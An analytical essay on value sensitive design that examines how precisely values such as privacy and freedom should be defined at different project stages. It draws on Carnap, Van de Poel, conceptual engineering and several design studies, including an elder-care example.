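IEEE 7000's vocabulary is most helpful with the alarm. His safety is the core value, quick help demonstrates that value, and the alarm is a disposition. The 30 seconds is a threshold in a requirement, and the team can test and change that figure without giving up anything that matters to the daughter.

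The questions could lead the team to consider the night carers even if nobody complained, because the first covers everyone affected. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021), participants in the process should also try to name the feelings of other people the system may affect. This might be enough for someone to imagine working all night in front of a camera. Once the team has thought of this, the rule against using people merely as a means gives it a strong reason to ask for the carers' consent.

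The man's refusal of carers from another ethnic group is the hardest test for the method. A simple utilitarian calculation counts his comfort in favour of the refusal, even though that comfort comes from prejudice, and rejects the refusal only if the harm to the carers is greater. The duty question could also fail if the team only asks him, because he may sincerely want everyone to follow the maxim that people should be washed by their own kind. To reject his maxim, the team has to examine it, for example by asking whether he could accept it if he were the carer whom clients kept turning away. If he said he could, the team would need an argument for equal treatment that did not depend on his agreement.

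## How precise a definition must be, and at which stage

A design team talks to people about their lives at the start of a project and gives engineers a list of testable requirements near the end. A single definition of values may not suit both tasks. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed criteria for judging whether a more exact concept is an improvement, and they help show where a loose definition works well and where it causes problems.

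### Carnap's four criteria

Carnap used "explication" to mean replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. In one of his standard examples, biologists replaced the everyday concept of a fish, which once covered whales, with a concept he called *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water. Biologists can say more about the animals the new concept groups together, and fishmongers can still use the old concept.

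Carnap wanted four things from the new concept, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on him, explains:

1. **Similarity.** People can use it in place of the old concept in the cases that matter, though it may differ a good deal elsewhere.
2. **Exactness.** It has clearer rules of use.
3. **Fruitfulness.** It helps people to state general laws, or to connect the subject with theories that already work.
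4. **Simplicity.** If several candidates do about equally well on the other criteria, the simplest is best.

Carnap thought that a concept can have several explications for different purposes, with no single correct one. A concept that is already clear enough for its purpose needs no explication.

Carnap required the new concept to be more exact than the old one. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, disagrees. He argues that *piscis*, the scientific replacement for "fish", would still be an improvement if it had as many borderline cases, because it is better in which animals it includes. Brun therefore requires only that the new concept be no vaguer than the old one. Design teams could learn from this, since an exact definition is of little use if it includes the wrong things.

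Carnap was thinking of theories, and Brun treats improving a concept for practical reasons as a related task with its own criteria. A design team has little need for general laws about values. A fruitful definition for a team is one that helps it notice what matters to people, settle disagreements and write requirements it can test.

### A loose definition in interviews and in analysis

VSD's 2006 definition, what people "consider important in life", works well in interviews. It is close to ordinary speech, so an 84-year-old can answer a question based on it without any philosophical explanation. It is also fruitful, because people mention things the team had not thought of. It is inexact, but the interviewer can ask follow-up questions.

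An interviewer does much less harm by recording something that turns out not to be a value than by leaving out something that is one. The extra entry wastes a minute of someone's time, but the team may never hear of the omitted value again.

In *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues used the broad definition when they studied an app that predicts flare-ups of a chronic lung disease and advises patients what to do. In a two-hour pilot workshop, three people from the researchers' own institute discussed scenarios in which the app raised a dilemma. The participants found it somewhat hard to name values, even with a reference list, and often gave personal examples instead. The facilitator turned the examples into value terms and checked these with the participants where possible, and the researchers categorised the rest afterwards. A stricter definition would probably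 have made the participants' task harder.

The researchers identified ten values, some of which show how a loose definition weakens analysis. One was "pressure on healthcare", which is a burden that nobody wants. The value behind it might be that everyone can see a doctor when they need to, that doctors do not burn out, or that insurance stays affordable. An app could serve one of these and neglect the others. The broad definition gave the researchers no reason to notice this choice or make it.

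Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept with a more exact one changes the subject instead of solving the philosophical problem. Carnap replied that many such problems come from imprecise language and disappear once people state them precisely. Brun thinks Strawson has a point when the ordinary concept is itself under study.

This distinction fits design projects rather well. An interviewer studying what a resident means by "peace and quiet" would change the subject by substituting a more precise concept. An engineer deciding how loud an alarm may be at night needs the more precise concept, and changes the subject only if that concept leaves out what the resident cared about.

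### Do all parties need to mean the same thing?

In November 2016, 41 researchers spent a week in Leiden discussing the future of VSD. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) presents the problems the group thought most worth solving. For one of these, Ian King and Annuska Zolyomi ask how a project can frame values so that "they say and mean the same thing to all parties", including researchers, the people who build the technology, policy makers, and anyone who reads about the project in a newspaper.

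King and Zolyomi want a widely accepted description of what a value is, a taxonomy of values, and some grounding in ethical theory. They also suggest that agreeing on a set of universal values would make the word "values" clearer. That seems doubtful, because a list does not explain why its items are on it. For example, they mention that Oliver Burmeister and two colleagues proposed adding freedom to VSD's values after studying older people in Australia. Reading the other 12 entries would not be enough to tell whether freedom belongs there.

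Their question combines the problem of defining "value" with the problem of defining a particular value, such as privacy. People can agree that privacy is a value but disagree about what it requires, or agree about what makes a morning peaceful but disagree about whether peacefulness is a value.

For most design decisions, a precise definition of the specific value at stake, such as privacy, matters more than a precise definition of "value". A team that is vague about what counts as a value will list some odd items, but vagueness about privacy may lead it to put the wrong camera in someone's bedroom. The definition of "value" becomes more important if the team lets some kinds of value override others.

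Northeastern University's course module *VSD in Practice* gives the example of free expression. Two teams that both list this value may moderate content differently, depending on how they define it. A team that defines it as "no censorship" will moderate as little as it can, while one that defines it as "facilitating maximum communication" may remove hate speech and bullying because they drive other people away.

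Van de Poel distinguishes four things that stakeholders may disagree about: whether a value is relevant to the design, how important it is, how best to understand it, and what it requires in that design. Better definitions help mainly with the last two. If a father and daughter mean the same thing by privacy, but she thinks his privacy matters less than his safety and he disagrees, redefining privacy will not reduce their disagreement.

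People can sometimes agree on a decision without sharing a definition of the values involved. Van de Poel borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on some issues but not on all the values or theories behind them. For example, a father and daughter might both accept a lock on the front door, he for privacy and she for security, but their agreement ends when they have to decide who should have the spare key.

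### From a value to a requirement

Van de Poel divides the work of making a value precise into conceptualisation and specification. Conceptualisation clarifies what the value means, largely independently of context. Specification turns it into norms and design requirements for a particular context. He arranges the results in a values hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and requirements at the bottom. In architecture, for example, beauty might lead to the norm that a building should follow the classical tradition, and then perhaps to a requirement that its front be symmetrical.

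A team can also start at the bottom and ask what each requirement is for. For the daughter's alarm, the 30-second requirement is there to get help quickly, and quick help is there to keep her father safe. Working upwards lets people begin with whatever they find easiest to say.

A blogger at the Delft Design for Values Institute (2018) pointed out that the three-level picture leaves out conceptualisation and proposed a fourth level for it. This is a good suggestion because a team that goes straight from "privacy" to "ask users for consent" has chosen one meaning of privacy, probably without considering any others.

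Van de Poel uses a health app to show how much a design depends on which conception of privacy is chosen. He takes three from the moral and legal literature and describes the design that each would lead to.

| Conception of privacy | What it requires | What the app would do |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Other people do not know the information | Collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously if it can, and delete it after some time |
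| Control | The user decides who receives which data, and for what purposes | Let users make and change these decisions, and keep a record of them |
| Contextual integrity | Data goes only where people find it fitting, such as to a doctor but not an employer | Follow built-in rules about sharing, which the team has to establish beforehand |

All three designs have weaknesses. An app built for secrecy might delete readings that the doctor needs next year. An app built for control relies on users to choose carefully, but many people will tap "agree" to dismiss the question. An app built for contextual integrity protects people who never open the settings, but somebody has to decide what is fitting, and a user with unusual wishes may be unable to change that decision. A team could combine the three, for example by collecting little, setting sensible defaults and letting users override them.

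The VSD list's definition of privacy is a version of the control conception, so a team that copies it makes a large design decision before comparing that conception with others.

The choice of definition also affects the older man who wants only his doctor to know when he gets up. If privacy means strict secrecy, the time would not be recorded at all, so even his doctor would not know. If it means control, only his doctor would know, as he wishes. If it means contextual integrity, his doctor would probably be allowed to know, but perhaps also the carer who helps him dress, since most people would think it fitting for a carer to know.

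A team can define a value too precisely too early. When two values conflict, Van de Poel suggests trying another adequate specification of one of them. A team that has already specified privacy as "no cameras" cannot consider a camera that shows only outlines unless it changes that specification.

New technology can also expose gaps in a conception of a value that seemed adequate. People found Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, intrusive even when it was not recording. A team that thought of privacy only in terms of information would have missed this.

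### Engineering a concept of freedom

Van de Poel's example does not show which conception of privacy a team should choose. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, want a general method for choosing a conception, or creating a new one if no existing one is adequate. They draw on conceptual engineering, the deliberate design and repair of concepts.

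They illustrate the stakes with autonomous weapons. Sparrow argues that nobody can be responsible for what a weapon does without controlling it, which he takes to require the ability to influence it causally. An autonomous weapon seems to rule this out. Himmelreich thinks it is enough that the outcome happens if a person orders it and does not happen otherwise. A designer who wanted somebody to be responsible would have to give up autonomous weapons on Sparrow's conception of control, but could build some on Himmelreich's.

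Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven's method starts with a discovery phase, in which the team works out what a concept currently does for people. In the justificatory phase, the team asks whether the concept should be doing that. In the constructive phase, it looks for the conception that would do the job best. It may keep an existing one, borrow one from another context or create one from scratch.

Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven apply this to freedom on a new social network run by a non-profit organisation. People are free on the negative conception if no external obstacles stand in their way, and on the positive conception if they can control their own destiny in their own interest. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven assume that the function of calling somebody free is to indicate that the person stands in a desirable relation to the powerful.

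Large social media companies could interfere massively in their users' lives. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven think that this power makes the relation between company and user undesirable even if the companies mostly hold back, and that neither conception of freedom captures the problem. They therefore borrow the concept of freedom as non-domination from political philosophy. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could take away every privilege at will. They tentatively conclude that the network should be decentralised, using blockchain or some other technique.

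This argument depends heavily on its assumption about the function of calling people free. Non-domination is almost certain to be the better definition if that function is to describe people's relation to the powerful, but negative freedom might be better if it is to say whether people can post what they like. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven admit that their assumption is simplistic, and they do not carry out the discovery and justificatory phases in full.

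They also find it plausible that stakeholders who asked for freedom would have meant a desirable relationship with the powerful. A real team could ask them what they meant. Some might only have meant that nobody should delete their jokes, and giving them a blockchain would address something they hadn't asked for. The method is still useful because once a team has said what a concept is for, other people can dispute that specific claim.

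### A robotics study with two definitions

A precise definition does little good unless the team uses it. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) set out to list the values at stake when people interact with social robots in healthcare, education and private homes. They searched four databases, screened 734 papers and kept 43. Two reviewers extracted 235 passages from the 43 and grouped them into 24 topics under nine values.

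The researchers then invited 14 experts in philosophy and the ethics of technology to focus groups. Six accepted, although the paper lists only five across the two groups. Each session lasted about two hours. On the experts' advice, the researchers replaced "honour" with "dignity" and "equality" with "equity". They also separated agency, their term for physical freedom, from autonomy, their term for freedom of thought. Their final list has 26 topics under eight values.

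They turned the list into a web tool, the HRI Value Compass, in which designers describe their robot's context and then work through the topics. Of the 46 people who joined a pilot study, 20 finished it, taking 70 minutes on average. Participants rated the tool's usability at 68.38 out of 100, about average for digital tools. They rated their workload at 48.17 out of 100, with mental demand much higher at 69.75.

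Participants tended to agree that the tool had helped them find values they would not have thought of otherwise (4.05 on a five-point scale). They were less sure that they would use it in their own studies (2.90). The pilot had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether they would have missed those values without the tool.

Abbo and colleagues adopted Scanlon's buck-passing account, which explains value in terms of reasons. They preferred it to definitions such as Schwartz's because it "imposes fewer constraints".

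Schwartz counts as values only the broad goals that people hold, whereas Scanlon's account could also cover a robot's openness about being a machine, or a patient's access to the data the robot collects. But Scanlon, unlike Schwartz, requires that there be good reason to respond favourably to whatever is valued. A man who wants power over other people has a value in Schwartz's sense, and a robot that helped him bully his wife would serve it. On Scanlon's account, the robot's usefulness for bullying gives nobody a good reason to favour it.

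Abbo and colleagues also connect their definition with Scanlon's contractualism, which they take to emphasise respect and consideration for individual preferences. But Scanlon judges a principle by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and disliking a principle is not enough to make rejecting it reasonable. So Scanlon counts more kinds of thing as valuable than Schwartz does, but he does not count something as valuable just because people prefer it.

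Later in the paper, Abbo and colleagues say they used Schwartz's definition to frame their values. The two definitions can conflict. If an older woman does not mind a robot recording her all day, the recording may threaten none of the goals she cares about, but she may still have good reason to object. Abbo and colleagues do not explain which definition would settle such a case.

The conflict probably made little difference to their list. The reviewers took the topics from published papers and the experts revised them, but the researchers don't report that anyone checked a topic against either definition, so the study provides hardly any evidence about which definition works better.

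### Elicit broadly, then examine

If a loose definition works well in interviews and a stricter one in analysis, a team could use each where it works. Van de Poel comes close to proposing this when he asks teams to scrutinise the values that stakeholders state. Northeastern University recommends a similar order, with working definitions only after the team has elicited potential values, and encourages teams to go back for more information when new questions arise. Together, these suggest a process like this:

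1. Ask people what is important to them and why, and write down everything.
2. Decide which stated values deserve support, and look for values that nobody voiced.
3. Compare several conceptions of each value, and choose one.
4. Turn the values into norms and requirements.
5. Test the design with the people it affects, and revise any of the earlier decisions.

The team must ask for reasons in the interviews and record them, because it cannot judge them later otherwise. It also needs other sources, because even a closer study of the interview notes may not reveal values that nobody voiced. It could consider everyone the technology affects, consult laws and codes of conduct, or ask questions based on ethical theories.

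The table shows how this might work for the older man's home. The requirements are only examples.

| Case | After the interviews | After examination | A possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Undisturbed morning tea | A stated value | The team supports a calm start to his day | Carers get no routine alerts during his tea |
| 2. Only his doctor knows when he gets up | A stated value | The team supports his control over the information | Only the doctor can see the time |
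| 3. No carers of another ethnicity | A stated value | The team rejects it, but supports his wish to feel at ease | The same few carers visit each week, whatever their ethnicity |
| 4. An alarm within 30 seconds | A stated wish | The team supports his safety, and treats 30 seconds as a guess | The alarm reaches somebody who can help, within a time the team has tested |
| 5. Filming the night carers | Nothing | The team adds their privacy and interviews them | The camera switches off while a carer is in the room |
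| 6. A green casing | A stated wish | Hardly a value, but cheap to grant | The casing comes in green |

Ziegfeld and colleagues did some filtering of this kind in a second workshop. They chose three of their ten values to save time, and used existing literature to break each into measurable factors, such as pain and stress for well-being. The participants were a pharmacist, a children's nurse, and a rehabilitation doctor who also had the lung disease. They discussed which factors mattered most, then placed coloured chips on scales to show when the app should recommend care at home, medication or contacting a professional.

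They added shortness of breath to the factors because pain is usually less relevant to this disease, so even an exact pain scale would have measured the wrong symptom.

They also agreed that the app should ignore staff shortages, because a shortage should not limit the care a patient receives. That may be right, but only three people decided it, all health professionals. Someone who couldn't get an appointment because the app kept sending other people to the doctor might have disagreed.

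The staged approach has had little testing. Ziegfeld and colleagues' two workshops had three participants each, and the researchers have not yet built the results into the app. Van de Poel says there are few good examples of projects that designed for several values from start to finish and then systematically evaluated the outcome. He adds that researchers have no good methods for checking whether a design embodies the values its makers intended.

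### Who does the filtering, and do participants know?

The examination stage gives power to whoever carries it out, just as choosing an ethical theory does. At the Leiden workshop, Borning and four other researchers wrote about power in VSD. According to Friedman and colleagues, they noted that social scientists already decide which stakeholders to hear, in what order, and what counts as data. A team without an examination stage therefore still filters people's values, for example when an interviewer decides that a remark about tea isn't worth writing down. If the team records every stated value and its reason for rejecting any of them, other people can at least challenge the decision.

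Van de Poel suggests collective deliberation, which would spread this power more widely. But he warns that when stakeholders negotiate a compromise, the powerful ones may get their way at the expense of marginalised groups and future generations. The same could easily happen in collective deliberation.

One safeguard would be to include the people who would bear the burden of supporting a value, such as the carers whom the older man wants to turn away. The team should also hear from him before it rejects his demand. It can meet him separately, since carers should not have to listen to a client explain why he does not want them.

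It is also unclear what the team should tell participants. Suppose an interviewer asks the man what is important to him in life, and the team later decides that part of his answer deserves no support. He could reasonably feel misled if he thought the team would act on whatever he said. VSD's account of informed consent begins with disclosure, so its researchers can hardly object to telling him beforehand that they may not support everything he values.

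However, telling him might make him less candid. In Ziegfeld and colleagues' first workshop, one participant thought patients might not admit to smoking if they felt judged. People may hide prejudices for the same reason, though the care service needs to know about them.

A general warning might be a reasonable compromise. The interviewer could tell him that the team will write down everything he says but will have to weigh it against what other people need. This is honest and doesn't hint at which answers the team would reject. It might still make participants less candid, and researchers could measure this effect by warning half of them before the interview and the other half afterwards. Once the team has decided, it should also go back to him to explain what it rejected and check that it understood him.

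Finally, critics could object that a staged project keeps VSD's double use of "value", the confusion King and Zolyomi wanted to remove. If a report says "residents' values include privacy", readers cannot tell whether the residents asked for privacy or the team thought the residents had reason to want it. Brun thinks that using one word for both an old concept and its replacement causes trouble only when nothing shows which is meant. Design documents often don't show this. The team can easily avoid the problem by writing "stated values" for what people told it and "supported values" for what it has decided to protect.
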